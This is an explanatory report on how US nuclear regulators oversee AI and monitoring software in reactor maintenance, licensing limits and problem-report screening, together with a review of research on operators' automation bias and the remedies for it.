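A plant owner can drop many inspections on its own authority, but not the tests that federal rules require. Section 50.55a of the regulations makes an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) testing code legally binding. Under this code, plants carry out inservice tests of certain pumps and valves at set intervals to show that they still work. Godbole and colleagues criticised the traditional approach because staff do the work at predetermined times, regardless of the equipment's condition, and because some of it is labour-intensive.

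A model that runs alongside these tests only adds information, and the owner normally needs no approval for it. If the owner wants the model to replace a required test, the NRC has to accept the substitution. It can do this for one plant at a time, or for many at once by accepting an ASME code case, which is an approved alternative to part of the code. The NRC's regulatory guide *Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* describes an acceptable way to build a testing programme around risk.

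The NRC has reviewed monitoring methods in detail when owners wanted to rely on them formally, whereas software that advises on a pump repair can go into service without a comparable review. For example, NRC staff audited a proposed approach to assessing the condition of electric cables, including cables that must work in an accident, and issued the audit summary in February 2026. According to the NRC, the proposal acknowledged that no single monitoring technique suits every cable, and required owners to confirm by testing that their chosen technique tracks the ageing of their cable's materials.

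The agency is also preparing for more substitutions. Iyengar, who heads an NRC research branch, listed work on alternatives to quarterly tests of check valves, which let fluid flow only one way. TerraPower, which is developing the Natrium reactor in Wyoming, intends to use continuous monitoring to meet a newer ASME testing standard, OM-2. Its chief plant engineer told the May 2026 meeting that maintenance engineers would use the data to schedule repairs and that the company hoped eventually to monitor nine units from one place.

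### How the NRC might decide what to examine

In February 2026 the NRC published a report on how much scrutiny different kinds of condition monitoring deserve. Its graded approach, as Iyengar summarised it, has four factors:

- *The risk significance of the monitored equipment*, using the four categories of 10 CFR 50.69.
- *The function of the monitoring*, which may describe the equipment's present state, diagnose a fault or predict a future one.
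- *The significance of a failure*, such as an incorrect action by staff or a malfunction.
- *The maturity of the technology*, from proven to novel.

This approach starts from the equipment being monitored, so a program can receive scrutiny even if it is itself non-safety. The hypothetical pump adviser from the start of the report would score high on every factor. It monitors an emergency pump and predicts how long the bearing will last, wrong advice could leave a failing bearing in service, and the technology is new. A simple vibration display for a minor turbine pump would score low on most factors.

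The approach can guide reviewers once they have something to review, but it doesn't require an owner to submit anything. The four factors also don't account for the other checks the plant still performs, which explained the difference between 0.2 and 1 missed faults in the example above.

The tabletop exercise at Argonne and Sandia national laboratories, a mock review, shows in more detail what an examination would involve. Argonne prepared an application for a monitoring tool, and Sandia developed a method for evaluating it (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*). The tool looks for faults in an Argonne test facility's system for purifying liquid sodium, the coolant in some advanced reactors. A physics model predicts the system's measurements, and a probabilistic program uses the differences between the predicted and actual measurements to rank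 possible faults by likelihood.

The evaluation had two steps. Reviewers first checked whether the application was ready for review, by rating it on a four-level scale for performance, bias and robustness, transparency, security and usability. They then used the same five subjects to judge how the tool affected the safety of the whole system. Their questions to the applicant covered, among other things:

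- how the developers had divided the data for training and testing;
- how the results changed after the removal of a faulty sensor;
- how staff would set the detection threshold;
- how they would know when the tool needed recalibration;
- how the tool would fit into existing maintenance procedures.

The usability heading included "too much trust in AI", which the eight questions in a 50.59 evaluation do not cover. Vilim and colleagues also warned that the best-performing model might not make the safest system, and wanted future work to set a model's required accuracy according to its effect on safety. By that standard, the 90% detection rate in the pump example could be high enough while the inspection continued but too low once it stopped.

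The exercise was easier than many real cases would be, because a physics model is easier to inspect than a large neural network. It was also a rehearsal that involved the agency, not a licensing decision. The Nuclear Energy Agency of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, organised a similar rehearsal for several countries at once. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how participants worked through a mock safety case for AI that detects anomalies in real time. Argonne researchers have since used the sodium facility to test faster licensing reviews with AI. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) reported cuts of 65% in time and up to 77% in labour. These figures measure only time and labour, and a faster review would still have to find the same problems.

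Participants in the NRC's meeting of May 19, 2026 discussed the agency's "regulatory hook", its legal basis for intervening, and how far its oversight extends to the monitoring of non-safety systems, a question the mock review had left aside. According to the NRC, the agency is preparing for any application that uses advanced monitoring to satisfy regulatory requirements, with particular attention to inservice testing. It remains unclear how the agency would treat monitoring that satisfies no requirement. The Maintenance Rule provides only a partial hook, because it reaches such software indirectly, through the equipment's performance. The meeting was for exchanging information, and the NRC had announced that it was not seeking comments towards regulatory decisions.

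### Reconciled data and the licensed power level

Plants also use software to calculate quantities that their operating limits depend on. The most important is the reactor's heat output, which the licence caps. The plant computer calculates it, with some error, mainly from the flow and temperature of the feedwater. Because of this error, safety analyses have traditionally assumed that the reactor runs at 102% of its licensed power. An owner who can show that the error is smaller can ask to run the reactor closer to the analysed level.

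One way to reduce the error is data validation and reconciliation. The software adjusts all the measurements slightly until they obey physical laws such as the conservation of mass, and it moves the least certain ones most. In mathematical terms, it finds the adjusted values x that minimise

Σ ((xᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ)²

where mᵢ is each measurement and σᵢ its uncertainty, subject to the condition that the flows and energies balance.

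Suppose two pipes join into one. Their meters show 50 and 50 units of flow, but the meter on the joined pipe shows 103. If all three meters are equally uncertain, the smallest set of corrections that balances the flows changes the readings to 51, 51 and 102. The uncertainty of the total also falls by about 18%, because the estimate now uses all three meters. It can fall further in a real plant, which has many more meters.

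The same example shows the method's weakness. If the two small meters were right and the third was faulty, the true total was 100. Reconciliation improved the total from 103 to 102, but it also made two correct readings wrong. A leak between the meters would cause a similar problem, because the real flows would not balance. Software therefore has to detect faults before it shares out the error. Metroscope, which sells diagnostic software, told the May 2026 meeting that it was demonstrating a fault-tolerant version at a US boiling water reactor in 2026.

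In 2024 the NRC approved power increases that use data reconciliation, according to Metroscope's slides, which the agency published with Iyengar's. For example, an owner that showed its power calculation was accurate to within 0.5% might raise its licensed power by up to 1.5% while the safety analysis stayed at 102% of the original level. At a 1,000-megawatt plant this is about 15 megawatts of extra electricity. Raising licensed power requires a licence amendment, so the NRC examines the case for smaller uncertainty before the owner uses it. Conventional reconciliation uses physics and statistics and need not involve machine learning, but it is a useful comparison for AI because the NRC reviews the software in advance when the owner asks for credit for its accuracy, even though the software moves no equipment.

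### Risk software and the time allowed for repairs

Some owners have obtained licence amendments that let them calculate how long a required pump may be out of service from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, instead of following the fixed times in the licence. The basic formula is simple:

allowed time = permitted added probability of core damage ÷ added frequency of core damage

The industry method that the NRC accepts for calculating how long equipment may stay out of service permits an added core damage probability of one in 100,000, sets a tighter limit for large radioactive releases, and caps the allowed time at 30 days. If the loss of a pump raises the estimated frequency of core damage by 0.0002 a year, the allowed time is 0.00001 ÷ 0.0002, or 0.05 years, which is about 18 days. If the true increase is twice as large, the allowed time should be nine days, but exceeding that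 limit would cause no visible problem in the plant.

Plants use the same arithmetic to plan ordinary maintenance, with software that shows the current risk as green, yellow, orange or red. EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026) explains how a plant can derive the colours from accumulated risk. For example, yellow can start at the level that would add a one-in-a-million probability of core damage in seven days, an increase of about 0.00005 a year. Some plants express the threshold as a ratio of current risk to baseline risk. If the baseline is 0.00001 a year, yellow starts at about six times the baseline, and if a revised risk model halves the baseline, yellow starts at about eleven times. The higher ratio is sensible because the added risk at the threshold is the same, but a planner who watched only the ratio could misread it.

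When an owner applies to calculate repair times, the NRC reviews the method and the risk model. After approval, plant staff calculate each repair time without asking the NRC again. Inspectors also check the risk assessments that precede maintenance, but that inspection does not include a review of the owner's whole programme.

These risk models are not machine learning either, but AI could supply some of their inputs. Metroscope has proposed using evidence from proven diagnostic tools to update risk estimates, which it expects would remove unwarranted caution. If a monitoring model indicated that a standby pump was in excellent condition, the risk software would calculate a smaller increase in risk from repairing the pump beside it, and the repair could legally take longer. A tool meant to advise maintenance planners would then help set an operating limit. Better information about the standby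 pump could make that limit more accurate, but if the model missed a fault, the plant would be allowed a longer repair when it most needed the pump being repaired.

### ThermalLimits.ai

ThermalLimits.ai, which Blue Wave AI Labs developed with Constellation and Southern Nuclear, uses a neural network to forecast thermal limits, but its role in the plant is less direct. Boiling water reactors limit how much heat the fuel may produce in any one spot, to protect the metal cladding around it. Engineers track one of these limits as a fraction that must stay below 1. While the reactor runs, a core monitoring system calculates the fraction using neutron detectors inside the core. Those measurements don't exist yet when engineers design the next load of fuel, so the engineers depend on a simulator.

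The gap between the simulator's figures and the later measurements varies unpredictably. If engineers leave a wide margin for it, they buy more fuel than they need, but if the margin is too small, operators may have to reduce power or move control rods unexpectedly. In *A Methodology for Thermal Limit Bias Predictability through Artificial Intelligence*, Tunga, Mueterthies and Nistor (2026) of Blue Wave trained a network to predict the measured values from the simulator's. They had data on 11 fuel cycles from one large reactor, and they held out each of the five latest cycles in turn and trained the network on the rest.

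The network reduced the average error by 72%. In each of the five test cycles, the simulator's average error was between 0.03 and 0.05, and the network's was between 0.01 and 0.02. The largest error in each cycle fell by about half, to between 0.03 and 0.05. Most of these tests were somewhat easier than real forecasting, because the training data included cycles later than the one under test. The exception was the most recent cycle, which was still under way, and its average error fell by more than 80%. The larger uncertainty is whether a network trained on one reactor works as well at another. Tunga and colleagues planned to study how the model performs on combined data from several reactors.

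Southern Nuclear (2025) gives a similar figure for the commercial product, a reduction of up to 75%. Nuclear News reported that Blue Wave has also described the product as "ensuring compliance with technical specifications". This overstates what a forecast can do, because the core monitoring system still determines whether the reactor is within its limits. If a forecast puts a fuel design at 0.97 and the true value is 1.01, operators should see the limit approaching and reduce power before they reach it. The error would cost money, but it would threaten the fuel only if the monitoring system or the operators' response also failed. However, owners buy the software partly so that they can design with less margin, which makes that monitoring more important.

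Blue Wave AI Labs tested its own model, and the Department of Energy paid for some of the work. Tunga and colleagues describe no NRC review of the network, and planning software of this kind would not ordinarily need one as long as the approved monitoring system calculates the limits. In a Blue Wave announcement, Constellation's fuels vice president described the tools as a complement to traditional engineering practices.

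Other ideas from the same government-funded project would come closer to the protection system. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water* (2023) lists "virtual" neutron detectors that would stand in for real ones during calibration, and adjustable thresholds for the detectors' trip units. Readings from the real detectors feed the reactor's automatic shutdown system as well as the core monitor. If a calculated reading entered a protection channel, the software would become part of a safety system and have to meet safety-system requirements. Blue Wave's software already influences which real detectors plants rely on. Constellation used it at Limerick in 2023 to take a drifting sensor offline, according to the Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions*.

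### Which problem reports get formal correction

Appendix B requires plants to promptly correct any "condition adverse to quality", roughly a fault or a departure from requirements that could affect safety. Plants do this through a corrective action programme. Anyone on site can file a report, and a typical plant receives 10,000 or more a year, according to NEI's *CAP Intelligent Advisor*. The reports cover everything from cracked pavements to faults in emergency equipment. Traditionally, a committee from several departments reads them and decides how serious each problem is, who should deal with it and what work should follow.

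The important label shows whether the report describes a condition adverse to quality. If it does, the plant has to correct the fault formally and keep records of the work; otherwise, the report may go to an ordinary work list or be closed. Staff act on the label, but the legal duty depends on the actual condition, so a wrong label doesn't excuse the owner.

AI can learn to assign these labels from years of past decisions. EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) is the most detailed guide. Nuclearn, which sells such software, wrote it under contract. The guide advises introducing the software in stages, first to make recommendations while people still decide everything, and later to handle the reports for which its confidence scores are highest. One utility ran its system in recommendation mode for about a year before it let roughly 10% of reports skip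 the screening committee. Managers still reviewed those reports, with the software's answers already filled in.

For the reports that skip the committee, the software is no longer giving advice at the screening stage, since it assigns the label. The guide sets the confidence it should need by comparing costs:

minimum confidence = cost of an error ÷ (cost of an error + saving from a correct automation)

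In the guide's example, an error costs $2,400 and a correct automated decision saves $100, so the software should act alone when it is at least 96% confident. The guide advises plants to start with a higher threshold, because models are often overconfident and one highly visible error could damage trust or draw regulators' attention.

The formula assigns every error the same average cost. Many errors are trivial, such as sending a report to the wrong department. Others could leave a degraded safety pump without formal evaluation, and the average is a poor guide to those. EPRI's guide acknowledges that some errors have serious consequences, and suggests rules to keep certain reports, such as those about safety culture or from auditors, away from the software. EPRI also expects plants to keep sending the most serious problems to people.

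The guide compares the software with people, for whom it gives an anecdotal figure of 95% to 99% accuracy on most decisions. The comparison is fair in principle because committees also make mistakes, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on this task. EPRI's guide gives a typical split of 80% minor reports, 19% more serious and 1% most serious. Software with 96% accuracy would make 400 errors in 10,000 reports. If all 400 were serious reports labelled as minor, the software would miss one in five of the 2,000 serious reports. Errors also accumulate across fields. If software fills in ten fields with 95% accuracy each, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of reports will have no mistakes.

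Developers can design against the dangerous kind of error. The same utility built a model to help engineers identify the equipment failures that count under the Maintenance Rule. The model could answer only "no", to clear a report, or "indeterminate", to pass it to an engineer. Its developers estimated that it could handle about 40% of the decisions, and at first they showed its answers to engineers for information only.

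The first automated systems entered service between 2017 and 2019 with "minimal regulatory scrutiny", according to EPRI. By 2021 the NRC was paying more attention, but early signs suggested that it would focus on technology that directly affects plant operations rather than on administrative processes such as sorting reports. Plants and their vendors have therefore been the main reviewers. Yet the NRC depends on the problem reports too. Speakers at an NRC workshop in August 2021 described the corrective action programme as a cornerstone of reactor oversight and saw automation as a way to give inspectors better information. Better trend data could help inspectors find patterns, but they are less likely to notice a serious fault that has been labelled minor, and the NRC is cutting the hours they spend on how plants handle problems.

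As its main safeguard, EPRI's guide recommends that plants use the normal process for a sample of the reports the software could have handled, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. This also provides the fresh human decisions that training needs, because a model that learns from its own labels becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. A small sample can easily miss serious errors when they are rare. If 1,000 reports a year qualify to skip the committee, 1% of them carry a wrong label that hides a real fault, and the plant checks 100, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the sample will contain none of those mislabeled reports.

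## Automation bias and what experiments with operators found

The safeguards around maintenance and screening software depend on people checking its output. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested how well people do this, first with pilots and later with plant operators, radiologists and reactor crews. Laboratory volunteers often follow wrong advice, and so do some experienced professionals. Licensed reactor crews in a realistic simulator showed little of the harm expected from the laboratory results, but the software in that experiment apparently never gave them wrong advice.

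### Commission, omission and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to overlook problems the automation misses, even when contrary evidence is available. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. The engineer in the pump case would make one by postponing the repair on the tool's recommendation although the raw vibration readings showed a failing bearing. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the software did not flag it. FirstEnergy's operators did something close to this before the 2003 blackout.

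*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts an error as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence within reach and a workload that left a reasonable chance to check it. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias if the flight instruments plainly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. By that standard, an engineer with four minutes for each recommendation may be overworked rather than biased, and a training course on automation bias would not solve the problem.

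Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about it and follow the software anyway. The distinction matters to designers because showing the raw readings beside the recommendation helps an engineer who would not have looked them up, but does much less for one who has seen them and trusts the software more.

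Complacency means watching a system too loosely, whether or not anything goes wrong. An operator who barely glances at the instruments because the software has always worked is complacent even when it works again. Neville Moray, a human-factors researcher, thought people used the term too freely. If a system fails once in ten thousand hours, even an ideal observer would check it only occasionally, so an operator who rarely checks is complacent only if the failure rate and the stakes call for checking more often.

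Justified trust is hard to tell from automation bias because both lead an engineer to follow the tool when it is right. If a tool diagnoses pump faults correctly 95% of the time and engineers working alone manage 85%, an engineer who always follows the tool makes 5 errors in 100 cases instead of 15. An investigator who looked only at those five errors might attribute them all to automation bias. Better evidence would be whether the engineer still follows the tool when the readings show it is wrong.

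People can also rely on a tool too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people often abandon a forecasting algorithm after they see it make mistakes, even when it has outperformed them. The power system experts at ERCOT who hesitate to follow opaque models may be relying on them too little, or they may have good reason to hesitate.

### Why people stop checking

Divided attention is the best-documented cause of automation bias. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers a simulated flying task with several jobs to do at once, while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it swung between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did well, so the problem was mostly that the other jobs needed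 their attention. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too, such as reading heart traces, so divided attention doesn't explain all of it.

Some people also defer to the computer because they presume it is an expert. How much this matters seems to depend on how easily they can see the contrary evidence. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of work by Linda Skitka's group, people's belief that computers have superior judgement strongly predicted whether they followed wrong advice when all the data was in front of them. When the data was harder to find, vigilance and effort mattered more than this belief.

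Diluted responsibility may also contribute to automation bias. People often try less hard in groups than when working alone, and some researchers think operators treat software as another member of the crew. A reviewer may assume that the software has done the analysis, while its developers assume that a reviewer will catch its mistakes. There is less evidence for this cause than for attention.

The remaining cause is experience. If a tool gives wrong advice once in 200 recommendations and a proper check takes 15 minutes, an engineer who checks everything spends 50 hours for each error found, and may go months without finding one. Skipping a check saves time and almost always does no harm, so the engineer becomes more likely to skip the next one. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. It gets worse as the tool improves, because checks find errors less often, although the total number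 of errors may still fall.

### Engine fires and simulated flights

Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who worked with NASA, reported the best-known early experiment in 1992. Pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots did so despite contradictory cockpit indicators, compared with 25% of pilots who used a traditional checklist. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and others, airline pilots received a false automated warning of an engine fire that no other instrument supported. The pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. More experienced pilots were also more likely to miss problems that the automation did not flag.

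In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka isolated the effect with a simpler design. Her group had 80 undergraduates do a flight-like computer task with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave wrong directions on six others. The table shows the average number of events students handled correctly.

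| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it did not flag | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave wrong directions | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students using the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Those using the aid also followed its wrong directions an average of 3.92 times out of six, and all but one did so at least once.

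Still, the aid improved overall performance, and whether it was worth having depends on how serious each error is. It gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 on the other 12. If an error on one of those 12 had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary error, the aid would have done net harm. If all errors had been equally serious, the aid would have helped overall unless it failed on more than roughly one event in five. Both thresholds are rough, because the researchers counted any response to an unflagged event as a success, a looser standard than they used for ordinary events.

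The students estimated on average that the aid was about 81% reliable in flagging events, when it was actually 94% reliable. Yet they followed it over gauges that they knew to be accurate. This counts against the idea that automation bias is simply excessive trust, and suggests that surveys of operators' trust in a tool may reveal little about how they will act.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, that both have much to do with attention, and that both affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not remove either problem, and instructions to check did not reliably prevent automation bias. They also found that conditions that make the bias worse include software recommending a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, and users not being told how likely it is to be right in each case.

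### The 2014 meta-analysis

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to test whether more automation brings larger penalties when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree depends on both the stage in Parasuraman's four-stage model and the level of automation within that stage. The team ranked each experiment's conditions and calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 when two rankings are opposite to 1 when they match.

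Higher degrees of automation were associated with better routine performance (0.51, from 16 experiments) and somewhat lower workload (−0.24, from 12). They were also associated with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over manually (−0.34, from nine), and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29, from 11), meaning a person's understanding of what the system is doing and what will happen next. In the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, the gain in routine performance was larger (0.68) and the loss after a failure was much larger (−0.90).

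Those six experiments are the strongest support for treating recommendations as riskier than analysis, but the −0.90 figure appears to come from only two of them, because the other four have no result for performance after a breakdown. The method also counted only whether a difference was statistically significant, so it cannot measure the size of the harm. Most of the experiments used students, and only three used experts.

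The breakdown measure also covers only part of the problem an AI adviser poses, because it records how people perform when the tool disappears. When people followed a tool that was still running but wrong, the team counted this as one of many signs of poor situation awareness. The meta-analysis therefore gives only indirect evidence of whether operators will catch a bad recommendation.

### Experiments with plant and grid tasks

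Some of the nuclear results fit the meta-analysis well. In an experiment by Tao (2021) on emergency operating procedures, a high level of automation gave good performance and lowered mental workload, but also lowered situation awareness. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared several degrees of automation in simulated control of a steam generator. Two of the higher degrees gave the best combined results, including one in which the software acts once the operator consents. A combined score helps a designer choose a system for everyday use, but for rare failures the designer would want separate figures, because good routine results can outweigh a bad one in the total.

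Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, working with colleagues in Ireland and elsewhere, ran the experiments that come closest to testing an AI adviser in a plant control room. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with a few staff members. Each trained for an hour on a simulated formaldehyde plant, then had an hour to deal with three faults. One group worked with paper procedures and unsorted alarms, another with paper procedures and prioritised alarms, and a third with procedures on screen. The fourth group also had an AI system that suggested what to do.

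Many people in the AI group ignored it and used the screen procedures, and some turned to it only when they lacked time to follow a procedure properly. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. People who tried to follow the AI and the procedure together sometimes thought the two conflicted, which hurt their performance, and some then stopped using the AI. Others skipped crucial steps while using it. Amazu and colleagues therefore saw under-reliance at least as often as over-reliance. This fits a tool that people have used for an hour, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat one they had used for three years. The tendency to turn to the AI under time pressure deserves more attention, because operators are least able to check its suggestions when they are in a hurry.

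Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed data from 47 participants who worked with or without AI support on the same kind of plant. Support improved performance and reduced workload. The findings on situation awareness are harder to interpret, because Abbas and colleagues report an increase in the summary but warn in the introduction of a possible reduction and of over-reliance. They also cite a 2012 experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a system that identified the right abnormal operating procedure for a nuclear plant cut errors and decision time by about 25% each.

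Experiments with grid operators have hardly begun. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a neural network that recommends how to prevent overloads after the loss of a line or generator. They measured the user's heart rate variability, which falls as mental workload rises, and recorded completion time, trust, the size of the changes made to the grid and any remaining violations of its limits. They had only one pilot participant, so the study demonstrates a method but cannot show how operators behave. They also found it hard to define a correct answer, since operators can fix most grid problems in several ways. Without a correct answer, a researcher cannot easily tell whether an operator who followed the software relied on it too much.

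### Licensed crews in a full-scope simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have challenged the lumberjack effect with evidence from much more realistic settings. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four earlier studies, most of them from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway with its own control room simulators.

In a 2009 study, operators supervised automation that took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power, while plant experts watched for moments when a crew lost track of the process. The researchers found 17 probable cases, but after closer analysis they concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. For a 1998 study, they had tried to score how automated each of six realistic scenarios was, and found that different reasonable formulas could justify almost any ranking. They argued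 that the automation and the task may be inseparable in real work.

The other two studies tested computerised procedures, both in 2002. In one, automated procedures made routine work faster but did not change performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. The participants worked alone, and Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators, so the study is weak evidence about licensed crews. Jamieson and Skraaning published the last and most important study in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope reactor simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the reverse of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and on performance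 during failures did not appear.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested how crews handled a fault in the plant, not a failure of the automation. A valve did not close, but the procedure software kept working, and a more capable assistant might well help a crew manage such a fault. To test the lumberjack effect, the software itself would have had to stop or suggest a wrong step. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, which experienced operators know anyway, and not what those readings were at the time. When rating their own experience, the crews reported more of the predicted problems as automation increased.

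The reply also raised the issue of sample size, because the study had only eight crews in each counterbalanced group. If all eight crews in a group handle a fault correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 faultless trials, and too few licensed crews have time for that.

The criticism is persuasive on the main point. The 2019 experiment is good evidence that licensed crews can use highly automated procedures without losing their ability to manage a plant fault, which many critics did not expect. But it is not evidence about how crews respond to wrong advice. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings and that the question remains open.

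The debate has since moved to what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation safety events to challenge overly narrow definitions, and the dispute has drawn fifteen published commentaries. The definition matters for advisory AI because its most worrying failures are outputs that look normal, and an experimenter who counts only a software crash or a blank screen would not test for them.

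### Why laboratory and simulator results differ

Licensed operators are better trained than students, but trained professionals also show automation bias. Mosier's engine fire experiments used pilots. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The most experienced readers classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced dropped from about 80% to about 20%. Experience helped a good deal, but wrong suggestions still nearly halved the accuracy of the most experienced readers.

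*Novices as models of expert operators* reports that students can stand in for experts in workload studies if their tasks are simplified so that the mental demand matches. The NRC then planned to extend its own experiments to formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. Results about deference to automation may not carry over from students to operators, even if results about workload do, because students have no professional habit of distrusting a single gauge.

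Skitka's group also found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the automated aid didn't flag and to follow its wrong directions. Reactor crews have formally divided roles, which the test crews lacked. This probably helps, but the crew at Three Mile Island still misread a gauge together.

Procedures probably explain more. Checking takes little effort for a reactor operator, who is expected to confirm an important reading on a second instrument and can compare a step in a computerised procedure with the plant. A radiologist has no second instrument and can check a suggestion only by reading the whole image again. On this reasoning, how far people defer depends largely on how much effort a check takes, which varies widely among advisory tools. An operator can confirm a recommendation to isolate one steam generator against radiation readings in seconds.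 No reading can confirm advice that a pump bearing will last seven more months, so an engineer who wants to test it has to redo the analysis.

Experiments also make tool failures too common. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in little more than an hour, so students had many chances to learn that it was unreliable. In a plant, an advisory tool might be wrong a few times a year, which gives an engineer almost no practice at catching its errors. Laboratory results could therefore understate automation bias. Simulator results could also understate it, because instructors use simulators mainly to rehearse faults. Crews come expecting them and are likely to be more alert than at four in the morning on an uneventful shift.

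### Do explanations help?

Most direct tests of explanations were done outside control rooms, and they cast doubt on ERCOT's hopes for explainable AI. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Language models make automation bias worse because they can produce a fluent explanation for any answer. The plant and grid experiments above tested other kinds of software, and few controlled experiments have yet tested language-model advice to reactor or grid operators. The closest evidence comes from a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which 308 ordinary users answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

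The result on sources is encouraging for nuclear tools such as NIVA and TroubleBot, which cite the documents behind their answers, though the citations help only if engineers open them. Nuclear engineers have more reason to do so than volunteers in an experiment, but they also have hundreds of reports to get through.

Transparency is a related idea with better results. A transparent display shows what the automation is doing and what it is trying to achieve, so that operators can follow it as it works. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes tests of the idea in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, add that after automation fails, plant owners and regulators need to be able to trace what it did. A systematic review of 17 experiments on tasks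 such as choosing between plans for unmanned vehicles, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found promising gains in situation awareness and performance, generally without extra workload. Transparency may do better than explanations because it gives operators something they can compare with the plant, whereas an explanation often just gives them reasons to agree.

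### Judging first, seeing failures and being accountable

The most direct remedy for automation bias is asking people to decide before they see the advice, since this makes them do the analysis. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 along with two other measures, delaying the advice and showing it only on request. Together, the three measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, which is a problem for vendors who have to sell the software.

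Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried the same remedy in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They took no longer over the task, despite the usual objection that the remedy takes too much time. That objection might still hold in an emergency, when operators have no time to write down a view first.

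A remedy that makes engineers rely less on all of a tool's advice, right or wrong, can do harm. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right. Engineers reject 4% of the right ones and follow 60% of the wrong ones, which makes 38 mistaken rejections and 30 commission errors. If a remedy raises the rejection rate for right advice to 8% and cuts the share of wrong advice they follow to 40%, it prevents 10 commission errors but adds 38 mistaken rejections. That could be worthwhile if a commission error leaves a failing emergency pump in service and a mistaken rejection only leads to an unnecessary inspection, but it would not be for a tool that ranks paperwork.

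Some of the best evidence in process control supports exposing operators to a decision aid's failures during training. In a 2008 study by J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used a decision aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had met rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, but they still did not check everything they should have. In later experiments, Manzey's group found that failures change behaviour more than a long run of good performance does. They also found that some people who follow wrong advice have looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in, a problem that warnings and better layouts may not fix.

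Reactor crews could adopt this remedy more easily than workers in most fields, because they already train regularly on simulators. Drills without the safety parameter display do not prepare crews for a plausible wrong answer, so instructors would have to make the advisory system occasionally give bad advice without warning. Maintenance engineers, who use most of the AI now in plants, have no such simulator, but a plant could slip old cases with known outcomes into their queue.

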